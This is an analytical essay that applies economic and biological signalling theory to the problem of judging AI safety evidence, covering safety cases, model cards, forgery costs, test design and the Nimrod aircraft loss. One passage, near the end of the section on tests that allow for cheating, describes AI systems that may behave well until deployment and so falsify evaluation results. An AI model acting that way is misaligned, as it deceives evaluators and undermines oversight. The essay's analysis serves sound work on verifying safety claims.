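# Which AI Safety Evidence Is Hard to Fake Without Doing the Work

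## Safety evidence and the theory of signals

AI safety evidence is the material that AI developers publish or give to regulators to show that a system is safe enough to release or keep in use. It includes written arguments, test results and reports from people who tried to make the system misbehave. Most of it comes from the developer or someone the developer hired. The developer knows how many tests its staff ran, how hard they tried and what they left out. A regulator, auditor, insurer, board member or customer sees only the finished document, so a developer that did very little work has a strong incentive to publish one that looks like a thorough developer's.

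Economists call this a problem of asymmetric information. Since the 1970s, economists and biologists have developed signalling theory to work out when a message from the better-informed side should be believed, even though that side could gain by lying.

### What developers publish, and who relies on it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which they hold. Its illustrative objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer writes the case, a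 reviewer (ideally an independent one) checks it, and a board of directors or a regulator relies on it to decide whether the system goes ahead.

A model card, or system card, is a document the developer publishes with a model that describes the model and how it was tested. An evaluation report covers only the tests, but in more detail, including the method, the results and sometimes the code used to run them. Customers, journalists and outside researchers rely on the card, which is often the only account they get, while auditors and regulators need the evaluation report.

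A red team attacks a system on purpose, for instance by looking for requests that slip past its safeguards. A red-team result records what the team tried and what worked. The developer's own release team relies on it first, and then anyone who reads a safety case built on it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) shows how the argument that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe can depend on such a result. A red team lists the ways someone might cause a catastrophe with the system's help, then designs stand-in tasks that the system would have to manage before it could do the real thing. Testers train the system on those tasks, and it still fails. The conclusion follows only if the training brought out what the system can do and the red team was about as inventive as the people it stood in for, and readers can't check either condition from a statement that the system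 failed the tasks.

### Spence's model

The standard account of how a hidden quality can become visible comes from Michael Spence. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. An applicant who is half as productive as another looks the same at the interview, but the employer can see each applicant's education.

In Spence's example, a worker in Group I is worth 1 to the employer and a worker in Group II is worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a Group I worker *y* in effort and money, and a Group II worker *y*/2. If the employer expects anyone with at least an amount *t* to belong to Group II, it pays 2 to those who reach *t* and 1 to everyone else. Workers then have no reason to get any amount other than zero or exactly *t*, because education short of *t* or beyond it adds to their costs without raising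 their pay.

A Group I worker who buys no education ends up with 1, and one who buys *t* ends up with 2 − *t*. Group I therefore stays out when *t* is greater than 1. A Group II worker who buys *t* ends up with 2 − *t*/2, which beats 1 when *t* is less than 2. Put together, the threshold separates the groups when

1 < *t* < 2.

At *t* = 1.5, a Group II worker nets 1.25 by studying and a Group I worker would net only 0.5, so only Group II studies and the employer's expectation turns out to be right. At *t* = 0.8 everyone studies, so the diploma carries no information. At *t* = 2.5 nobody studies. Education doesn't raise anyone's productivity in this example, and it informs the employer only because of which workers find it worth getting.

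In general, a signal is a separating signal when the gain from sending it is more than it costs those who have the quality and less than it would cost those who lack it. Spence treats a higher cost for those who lack the quality as a precondition, but that alone is not enough.

Every threshold between 1 and 2 separates the groups equally well, but a higher one costs Group II more and gives the employer no more information, so a demanding requirement can be pure waste. The right costs also make separation possible but don't guarantee it. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) notes that in the two-type game, a pooling outcome, in which both types send the same signal, can survive under the same condition. For example, if a regulator approves every applicant regardless of what they submit, applicants will submit the minimum.

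### A worked example

Suppose that approval to release a model is worth 100 to a developer. One developer is competent and has done its safety work, and another has not done the work. The regulator can ask for a written safety policy or for a blind test, in which an outsider sets questions that the developer has not seen. Each item of evidence has an honest cost, which is what it costs a developer that has done the work, and a forgery cost, which is what a convincing version would cost a developer that has not.

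| Evidence required | Honest cost | Forgery cost | Competent developer nets | Incompetent developer nets | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 20 | 30 | 80 | 70 | Both |
| Policy four times as demanding | 80 | 120 | 20 | −20 | Competent only |
| Blind test | 20 | 150 | 80 | −50 | Competent only |

A written policy costs a competent developer 20 and an incompetent one 30. Both will still submit one, because the reward is worth 100, so the policy doesn't help the regulator tell them apart. If half of all applicants are competent, so are half of those who submit a policy. A blind test also costs the competent developer 20, but it lets the regulator distinguish the two.

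A regulator could also separate the two developers by asking for far more policy, as the middle row shows. But producing policy honestly costs two thirds as much as forging it, so any requirement demanding enough to keep the incompetent developer out will cost the competent one at least two thirds of what approval is worth. The wider the gap between honest and forgery costs, the less the competent developer has to spend to distinguish itself.

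The result also depends on the prize. Raise the value of approval to 200 and the incompetent developer nets 50 from faking the blind test, so the same test no longer separates anyone. (The figure of 150 also takes for granted that the developer cannot tamper with the test, a possibility that economists model separately.)

### Cheap talk, and signals that turn into it

Cheap talk is a message that takes no money or effort to send, whether it is true or false, and that nobody can hold the sender to. "Safety is our first priority" is cheap talk, since both developers in the example can publish it for free. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI companies and argues that statements of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own. To do so, they would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour. One of the properties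 Rosenstock lists to check is "fakeability", which is how hard it is to send the signal without doing what it is meant to indicate.

Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome. If one person sees how a coin landed, another has to guess, and both win a prize for a correct guess, the first has no reason to lie. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, found that cheap talk can be honest even between relatives whose interests overlap only in part. A regulator can probably take a developer's word on whom to call in an emergency, but their interests may differ on whether the model should be approved.

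A message that used to take effort can become cheap talk when it gets easier to produce, and language models have done this to at least one kind of writing. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online labour market. Before language models spread, an application one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped a worker as much as lowering their bid by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Afterwards, tailoring helped much less and no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform around April 2023, when it gave some workers a tool that wrote cover letters for them. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which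 are based on past jobs, rose by 22%.

The size of the resulting harm is less clear. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where applications carry no information, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. But Cui and colleagues saw no change in overall hiring or job completion in the months after the tool arrived. Employers may have had other information to rely on.

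Policies and model cards are prose too, so they have probably become easier to fake, just as cover letters have. In theory, some signalling can still work. In the model in *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026), workers can buy AI output and pass it off as their own, but the market can still tell workers apart, partly because the most able work harder to stay ahead of the buyers. Once workers can also sell such output and AI is abundant, the signal no longer depends on effort. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), the stronger type stands out through "hard evidence", which is harder to substitute, but only as far as the supply of that evidence allows. The table above suggests that regulators would treat honest developers better by asking for evidence other than prose than by asking for more prose.

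### Expensive evidence is not the same as good evidence

High cost alone may not make safety evidence reliable, although most biologists came to accept a similar idea about animal signals. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because a poor specimen could not carry the burden. In Zahavi's words, "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". The idea met resistance until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that most biologists took as proof.

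Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that signals can be honest without harming the signaller. In their simplest model, an animal can safely signal any level of quality up to its true one, but dies if it exaggerates. Every animal then signals its true quality, so receivers learn it and no animal is harmed. Real penalties are never so drastic, but Lachmann and colleagues proved that smoother ones also work, with arbitrarily little harm to honest signallers, provided that the harm rises steeply once a signal exceeds the truth. Where it cannot rise that way, honest signals may still do substantial harm. For example, a nestling's begging may attract predators whether or not the bird is hungry.

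Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reviewed the whole literature and recommended abandoning the handicap principle. They argue that Grafen's model never supported it. The model requires each increase in display to harm low-quality males more than high-quality males, which is Spence's condition again, but it does not require waste. Cronk, in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, had made the related point to anthropologists that some honest signals take few resources to produce, and that some of the burdens signallers bear do nothing to keep them honest.

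A signal is informative because it is costly to fake, even if it costs little to send honestly. Suppose the regulator in the example asks for a 300-page report that costs 90 to produce honestly and 95 to forge. Both developers send it, the competent one has almost nothing left, and the regulator learns nothing. If the regulator instead asks for a working log that the competent developer already has on file, the honest cost is 1, while the other developer would have to spend 150 to invent one. That request separates the two at almost no cost to the competent developer. The same test applies to costly conduct, so a company's decision to delay a release is informative only if the delay would have cost a careless company more.

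### Where the cost of cheating comes from

A signal can be kept honest by the burden of producing it, as with the peacock's tail, or by how its audience responds. Lachmann and colleagues compare the peacock with the male sparrow, whose black bib advertises fighting ability and takes almost no energy to grow. The bib stays honest because other birds can test it by picking a fight, and they attack males that exaggerate. A peahen can't test a peacock this way, because the genetic quality she is looking for shows only later, in her offspring. On this account, signals that are easy to produce work where receivers can check them and punish lies.

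Costs that receivers impose have a further advantage, which is that senders can't reduce them by finding cheaper ways to produce a signal. Senders always have a reason to look for such ways, and the cover letters show what happens when they find one. If, in the example, spot checks catch one false policy in four and the fine is 300, the expected cost of forging the written policy rises from 30 to 105. That is just above what approval is worth, so the policy now separates the two developers. If writing gets cheaper, a slightly higher fine or detection rate will keep them separated.

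The weakness of steep penalties is that they also fall on honest senders when the receiver reads carelessly. A sender is penalized for what the receiver thinks it signalled. If the same spot checks wrongly condemn one sound policy in ten, the competent developer's expected cost rises from 20 to 50. These penalties work best on claims precise enough for a checker to tell whether they are true.

An index is the extreme case, a signal tied so closely to the quality it shows that those without the quality cannot produce it at all. The term comes from the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper. According to *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025), they distinguished signals with a physical link to what they show from symbols, whose link is arbitrary. (Spence used "index" for any trait, such as age, that an applicant cannot choose to alter.) For example, two red deer stags begin a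 contest by roaring at each other. According to *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, the loudness and length of the roaring show how formidable each stag is, which his rival uses to decide whether to fight or leave. If loud, long roaring takes a strong body, a weak stag cannot do it, however much he would gain.

Penn and Számadó would call a supposedly unfakeable trait a putative index until someone has demonstrated the physical constraint that prevents faking. A claim that safety evidence "cannot be faked" calls for the same caution. Written evidence falls far short of being an index. The sentence "our red team spent a thousand hours on this model" is a symbol in Maynard Smith and Harper's sense, because a developer can type it just as easily if the red team did no work.

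## Estimating what a convincing fake would cost

Most safety evidence is harder to fake than a written assurance, but still possible to fake. To judge it, a regulator or auditor needs to estimate how much work a convincing fake would take. A rough estimate is often enough, such as whether it would take an afternoon or six months, and whether one person could do it alone.

### Pricing a fake

The judge first writes down exactly what the item is supposed to show, then works out the easiest way for a developer to produce the same item without doing the work. Next, the judge estimates the money, skill, time and accomplices this would require, and the risk involved.

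Suppose a developer states in a model card that twelve outside biologists spent three weeks trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model and failed. The easiest way to fake this is to hire nobody and write the sentence. That takes an employee a few minutes, requires no outside accomplices, and carries little risk as long as the biologists are anonymous. But if the judge asks for all twelve names and phones three of them, the developer needs twelve people willing to lie, because it can't know which three will be called. If each independently has a 5% chance of letting the truth out, the chance that at least one does is 46%.

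The request also changes which fake is cheapest. The developer might now hire twelve real biologists for an afternoon and exaggerate what they did. A judge who considers only the cost of an outright lie will overestimate the cost of a fake, so the judge needs to look for the cheapest fake again after each new request.

Security certifiers already rate the difficulty of attacks in much this way. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), a guide from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, scores an attack on the elapsed time, expertise, equipment, product knowledge and product access it requires. The general scale comes from the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for certifying secure products. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, lists the scale's points for each factor. An attack gets 1 point for time if it takes less than a week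 and 19 if it takes more than six months. It gets 0 points for expertise if a layman can do it and up to 8 if it needs a team with several kinds of expert.

The smart-card version scores each attack twice, once for working out the method and once for using it. Estimates of the effort needed to fake safety evidence should be split the same way, because a developer might spend weeks designing its first convincing set of fake test logs and an hour on the next.

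### Invention, selective reporting and honest error

Evidence can mislead in three ways. A developer can invent results for tests that nobody ran. It can run real tests and publish only the favourable results. Or it can be sincere but incompetent, running a test too weak to find the danger and believing the result. All three can lead to the same sentence in a model card, "we found no dangerous capability", but they take very different amounts of effort and money.

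The cost of selective reporting depends on how often a bad system passes by luck. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), a paper on how generative AI produces false positives in science, uses an example in which a baseless result looks convincing one time in 50. A researcher who tries 20 independent analyses and publishes the best one then has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of finding something convincing. After 35 tries, the chance is better than even. A developer that keeps going until a run looks good will need 50 runs on average, so its forgery cost is about fifty times the cost of one run, which may not be much for an automated test.

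Readers have a partial defence against selective reporting. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarizes an argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom that rational buyers assume the worst when a seller is silent about quality, which pushes sellers to disclose. Similarly, a regulator that sees four test results can assume that a fifth test went badly, but only if it knows that the developer ran five. Asking the developer to register its tests before running them therefore guards against selective reporting better than asking for more results.

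### When forging pays

Let *B* be the value of approval to the developer, *F* the forgery cost, *p* the chance that someone detects the fake and *L* the penalty if they do. A forger pays *F* whatever happens. With probability 1 − *p* it gets *B*, and with probability *p* it loses the approval and pays *L*. (The spot checks in the earlier example imposed a fine but left the approval in place.) Forging pays when

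(1 − *p*)*B* > *F* + *pL*,

which is the same as

*p* < (*B* − *F*) / (*B* + *L*).

With *B* = 100 and *L* = 200, a fake that costs 5 is worth making if the chance of detection is below about 32%, while one that costs 60 is worth making only if that chance is below about 13%. The table gives the cut-off for other penalties.

| Forgery cost | No penalty | Penalty of 200 | Penalty of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
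| 5 | 95% | 32% | 4.5% |
| 60 | 40% | 13% | 1.9% |

These figures are for a developer that can't do the work and must choose between forging and not applying. A developer that could do the work honestly for 20 has less to gain from forging. If forging costs 5 and the penalty is 200, it saves money by forging only if the chance of detection is below 5%.

Large penalties deter only developers that know they are forging, so they are less effective than they look in the table. A developer that spends 20 on a test too weak to find anything, and believes the result, expects to net 80. Because it isn't lying, it sees no risk of being punished for lying and leaves *pL* out of its calculation. It will submit the same report whether the penalty is 200 or 2,000.

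California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, forbids frontier developers to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The ban covers fabrication, and selective reporting might count as misleading. Sincere error is exempt unless it was also unreasonable, and showing that would require establishing what a reasonable developer would have done.

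An analysis by the California Legislature records that amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the law's requirement to publish a safety framework applies to companies with revenues of at least $500 million. Suppose that a release is worth $50 million to such a company and that the fake costs almost nothing. With a $1 million penalty, the company profits on average from forging unless the chance of detection is above 98%. This assumes that a developer caught lying loses its approval, but SB 53 does not require approval for a release. The total penalty is probably much larger than the fine, since a company caught lying could also lose customers and face lawsuits.

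The remaining factor is the chance of detection, which may be low for the claims that matter most. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, notes that twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Yet while most of machine learning has stronger expectations that others can see and rerun the work when a claim is more consequential, the paper argues that the reverse is often true in frontier safety.

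Product certifiers raise the chance of detection by rerunning tests. Under the Common Criteria method, the evaluator repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, which it may choose at random, and may enlarge the sample if the developer cannot explain a mismatch. If a developer reports 200 results and invented 20 of them, four random reruns will include at least one invented result 35% of the time, just above the 32% cut-off, and ten will do so 66% of the time. If the developer invented only four results, four reruns will include any of them just 8% of the time. A rerun also exposes an invented result only if the result was wrong, so a developer that guesses well may escape detection.

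### Tests that allow for cheating

A regulator that has little control over forgery costs or penalties can still change the test. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) worked out the best test for a regulator to use when the other side can secretly alter the test's inputs. Their main example is car manufacturers' use of software that cut emissions during tests but not on the road.

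In AI terms, each system has a true safety score, and the regulator wants to approve every system that scores 0 or more and no others. The developer wants approval whatever the score. It can make the score look higher than it is, but larger exaggerations cost more. The regulator announces the test in advance and cannot see the cheating.

One of the paper's illustrative cost functions shows why a strict standard helps. Approval is worth 1, and raising the apparent score by *d* costs 2*d*/(1 + *d*). If the regulator sets the pass mark at 0, the developer of a system at −0.5 can reach it for 0.67 and so cheats, as does the developer of any other failing system above −1. If the regulator sets the pass mark at 1 instead, raising a system from 0 to the mark costs exactly 1, which is all that approval is worth. Raising a system from below 0 costs more than that, so developers of those systems don't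 cheat. Developers of systems between 0 and 1 still cheat, but the regulator wants to approve those systems. The regulator therefore approves exactly the right systems, even though many of the scores are false. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and show that the best test depends on it.

A strict standard is not enough once the cost of cheating falls. Suppose that raising a score by *d* costs only 1.3*d*/(1 + *d*) and that no score can go above 2. Even with the pass mark at 2, the developer of a system whose true score is just below 0 can reach it for about 0.87 and come out 0.13 ahead. The best test therefore approves that system 13% of the time if it shows its true score. Its developer then gains nothing by cheating, and the regulator approves 13% of such systems instead of all of them. The chance of approval is lower for worse systems, falling to 2.5% for a system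 at −1 and zero for the very worst.

If cheating takes even less money or effort, the regulator also has to reject some systems that deserve approval, because developers of the worst systems would be tempted to fake a top score if it guaranteed approval. If cheating takes no money or effort, the regulator learns nothing from the test.

Detecting the cheating helps even if the regulator imposes no fine. Perez-Richet and Skreta show this first in a simpler version of their model, where systems are either safe or unsafe and the regulator can see how much cheating occurred. Suppose cheating is free, 30 of every 100 systems are safe, and approving an unsafe system does as much harm as approving a safe one does good. With a pass-or-fail test, the developer can get 30 unsafe systems to pass along with the 30 safe ones. Half the systems that pass are then unsafe, so the regulator is no better off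 than if it had approved nothing.

Perez-Richet and Skreta's remedy is to add a third grade. Without cheating, the 30 safe systems get 20 high grades and 10 middle ones, while the 70 unsafe systems get 10 middle grades and 60 low ones. Half of the middle group is safe, so the regulator is just willing to approve it, and it approves 40 systems in total. If the developer passes off 30 unsafe systems as safe, high grades double to 40. But most of the middle group is now unsafe, and the regulator sees the cheating and stops approving that group. It still approves 40 systems, so the developer gains nothing. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that in this two-type version the best graded test gives the regulator at least half the benefit of full information, even when cheating is free. They suggest that testing agencies report each result together with how much manipulation they detected.

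Several of the model's assumptions fit AI developers badly. One is that bigger lies take more effort. Typing 95% into a results table takes no more effort than typing 60%, and when all lies take the same effort, a stricter standard deters nobody. Raising the pass mark is more promising for a test that the developer's system has to take, such as a blind test. The developer in the model also knows its true score, which rules out honest incompetence. The regulator in the model designs the test, whereas SB 53 requires each large developer to define and assess its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

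The random approvals are probably the hardest part to carry over. Few regulators would knowingly use a lottery to decide whether to release a system that had failed a test for catastrophic risk. They might get some of the same effect by offering a restricted release to developers that report a near miss, which would also give developers a reason to report honestly.

The model also assumes that only the developer cheats. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) analyses evaluation as a game between an evaluator and an AI system that may act strategically, for instance by behaving well until deployment. Such a system could produce a false result without the developer knowing about it or paying for it. The evaluator's main protection in that game is a test that the system can't tell from real use.

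### How far AI lowers the cost

Generative AI makes it cheaper to forge anything made of text, images or plausible numbers, which includes most safety documents and many datasets. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) argues that it weakens two ways people show what they know or intend. One is the costly signal, as in Spence's model. The other is a proof of knowledge, which means doing something that would be very hard without that knowledge. For example, an engineer who can answer detailed questions about a test has probably worked on it, unless a chatbot could have supplied the answers.

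How much AI weakens the signal depends on how it changes the costs. If AI lowers the forger's cost to the honest cost, the signal no longer works. Wojtowicz and DeDeo say that some of the signal survives if AI halves both costs. Halving the blind test's honest cost of 20 and forgery cost of 150 gives 10 and 75. But with approval still worth 100, the incompetent developer now nets 25 by faking, so the test no longer separates the two developers. It would separate them only if approval were worth between 10 and 75.

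Kamitani and Shirakawa measure how much a convincing appearance should sway a judge by dividing the chance that real work looks convincing by the chance that a fake does. In their example, which concerns images reconstructed from brain activity, 95% of genuine results and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, a ratio of 1.06. A judge who started at even odds would become only 51% confident that a realistic-looking result was genuine. If the judge instead tests whether the image can be used to identify the original among 100 candidates, genuine results pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%. That ratio is 90, and a pass would make the same judge 99% confident. Generative AI lowers the ratio by making fakes look convincing more often. In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues had AI write research papers without running any experiments, and AI reviewers accepted them at rates of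 up to 82%.

Fakes can also hurt honest senders. On the freelancing platform that Cui and colleagues studied, tailoring became a much weaker predictor of callbacks even for cover letters written without the platform's AI tool, perhaps because employers could not tell which letters those were. Developers that write their safety documents themselves may lose credibility in the same way.

But cheaper fakes do not always lead to more forgery. Suppose AI cuts the cost of forgery from 60 to 5, while approval is still worth 100 and the penalty for being caught is 200. This makes forging worthwhile only where the chance of detection is between 13% and 32%. Below that range it was already worthwhile, and above it it still isn't. This fits Wojtowicz and DeDeo's view that the loss matters most where nothing else enforces honesty.

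AI also does little to make some parts of a fake easier. It can write an expert's report, but it can't easily get a real, named expert to vouch for it, or change a log that someone else holds. Kamitani and Shirakawa list other checks that a fake cannot easily pass, including computer-checked proofs, predictions about fresh data and physical experiments with criteria fixed in advance. Even these have limits. For example, a proof checker confirms only the statement it was given, which may not be the one that matters for safety.

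Another option is to assess people without letting them use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on training and screening skilled workers, suggests that such assessments may restore a signal's value. A regulator could question a developer's test team in person, without a model to help them. That would be a reasonable check on what the team knows, but a weaker one on a results file, which they could have generated the day before.

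AI also makes it easier to mislead by accident. A developer might ask a model to write an evaluation, get a professional-looking one that tests the wrong thing, and publish the result in good faith. Kamitani and Shirakawa stress that researchers who don't check their methods' false positive rate are usually following convention rather than committing misconduct. They recommend running the whole procedure on cases where the claimed effect is absent, to see how often it still produces a convincing result. For a safety evaluation, that means testing a system already known to be dangerous and counting how often it passes.

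## Reading policies, model cards and safety cases

A judge usually starts with a safety policy, a model card or a safety case. Most sentences in these documents take almost no effort to fake, but a few make claims that someone can check, and the judge should spend time on those. AI safety cases are too new to have much of a record, so the most useful example of a failed safety case comes from military aviation.

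### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air on its way to a mission over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received fire and smoke warnings eleven minutes later. They declared an emergency and turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling, run back along the fuselage and seeped into a bay that contained a very hot pipe.

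The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official findings quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

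The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary, in which Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

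BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe, H73, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team later worked through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

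The safety case also contained plain factual errors. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military aviation regulator's manual on safety cases, lists several of them.

| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the area | The area had neither |
| The hot pipe is in use only while the engines start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
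| Insulation keeps the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover some parts at all |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The crews and mechanics at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, could probably have corrected all four, but Haddon-Cave found that none of them had helped write the safety case and very few knew it existed. A reader could have caught the last one with simple arithmetic. At one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks a year would require about 3,400 aircraft flying continuously. Even if the rate applied separately to each of a hundred couplings, it would require 34.

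Nobody seems to have invented a fire extinguisher on purpose. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, an assumption that turned the safety case into paperwork. That was sincere error, but BAE Systems' silence at the handover was closer to selective reporting. The company later apologised and accepted full responsibility for failing to follow its own procedures (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

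The money and time spent on the safety case did not make it reliable. Reviewers could have rejected it without uncovering any deception, by reading the reports and counting the hazards still listed as open. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes a ministry that accepted the contractor's work with little review or challenge. The next easiest check was to walk up to an aircraft and look for the fire suppression system. Anyone can write in a few seconds that the system exists, but more writing won't convince a reviewer who has looked and found it missing.

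Haddon-Cave found similar problems in military safety cases generally. Many were very long, partly to justify invoices and partly to give them what he called a "thud factor". Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors tended to check the process that produced the safety cases, not whether they were right. He noted that the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard much the same about railway auditors, who followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice. A judge can therefore learn little from an auditor's signature on an AI safety case unless the auditor also lists what it checked.

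### What model cards leave out

The Nimrod reviewers could at least see the unresolved hazards, but many model cards lack the sections where a reader would expect to find such hazards listed.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, using data from October 2022. They found a section on training in 74.3% of cards, but one on limitations in only 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Their software found evaluation results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 47% of cards had an evaluation section and 39% had one on limitations.

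Few of these models could have caused a catastrophe (one example in the study generated tweets about Indian politics), so the gaps may have mattered little to the people who used them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller and newer study, found fuller cards on the same platform. Of the 100 cards it examined, more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed, but more than 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. The two studies used different samples and categories, so they can't show whether cards have improved.

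Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes and ran to about 600 words. Average weekly downloads rose by 29% over the next three weeks in one of two batches, but there was no clear effect in the other, which coincided with Thanksgiving. These cards were honest, and those of frontier developers are far longer. But someone who hadn't built the models could write a respectable card in less than an hour, and the cards may have led some users to download the models.

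The best overview of the large developers is an annual index from Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A middle group that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36. Some of the fall may be because the team changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. But companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, compared with 74% the year before.

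Most companies in the index disclosed extensive evaluations of their flagship models, but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model did well on a safety test because it behaves safely or because its training data included the questions.

The index rewards disclosure, so a high score does not show that what a company disclosed is true. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports and engaged more with the scoring, which suggests that the score partly measures effort spent on documentation. An omission is informative only to a reader who knows what could have been disclosed, so a judge can get more from the index by using its list of indicators to look for gaps. For example, AI21 Labs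 disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Someone who read only the 2025 material would have no reason to look for those figures.

### From test scores to safety claims

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, observed that in spring 2025 some companies had not released a report for their flagship models. They studied three of the most detailed reports of the time, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now well out of date, but their reports illustrate how the results may not support the conclusion, a problem that more detail alone doesn't fix.

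OpenAI concluded that o3 could not yet give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, but was close to being able to. It published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was reaching its limit. A reader who saw only the scores might well have concluded that o3 could already give novices that help. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its view, but it did not give them or say what score would have changed its mind.

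Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not yet help someone reliably through all the key stages of making such a weapon. Its evidence included six multiple-choice tests, with a chart that compared the results only with those of earlier Gemini models and showed the new model doing somewhat better. Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with human expert scores from other papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although on one of the six the experts had taken a harder version. The published scores therefore could not rule out the danger by themselves. They don't prove that the model was dangerous either, since answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it.

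Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It gave thresholds for many of its tests, which is more than the other two did, but it mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests it had based its decision on. It pointed out several times that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but that could be true even if both were dangerous.

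The reasoning was weaker in some cases than in others. Google DeepMind's results on cyberattacks were low enough to make its reassuring conclusion believable, even though the company did not say what result would have worried it.

If a developer never states a threshold for failure, its conclusion is very easy to fake, because the developer can publish the same reassuring sentence whatever the tests show. By Kamitani and Shirakawa's measure, such a sentence has a ratio of 1 and should not change a judge's confidence.

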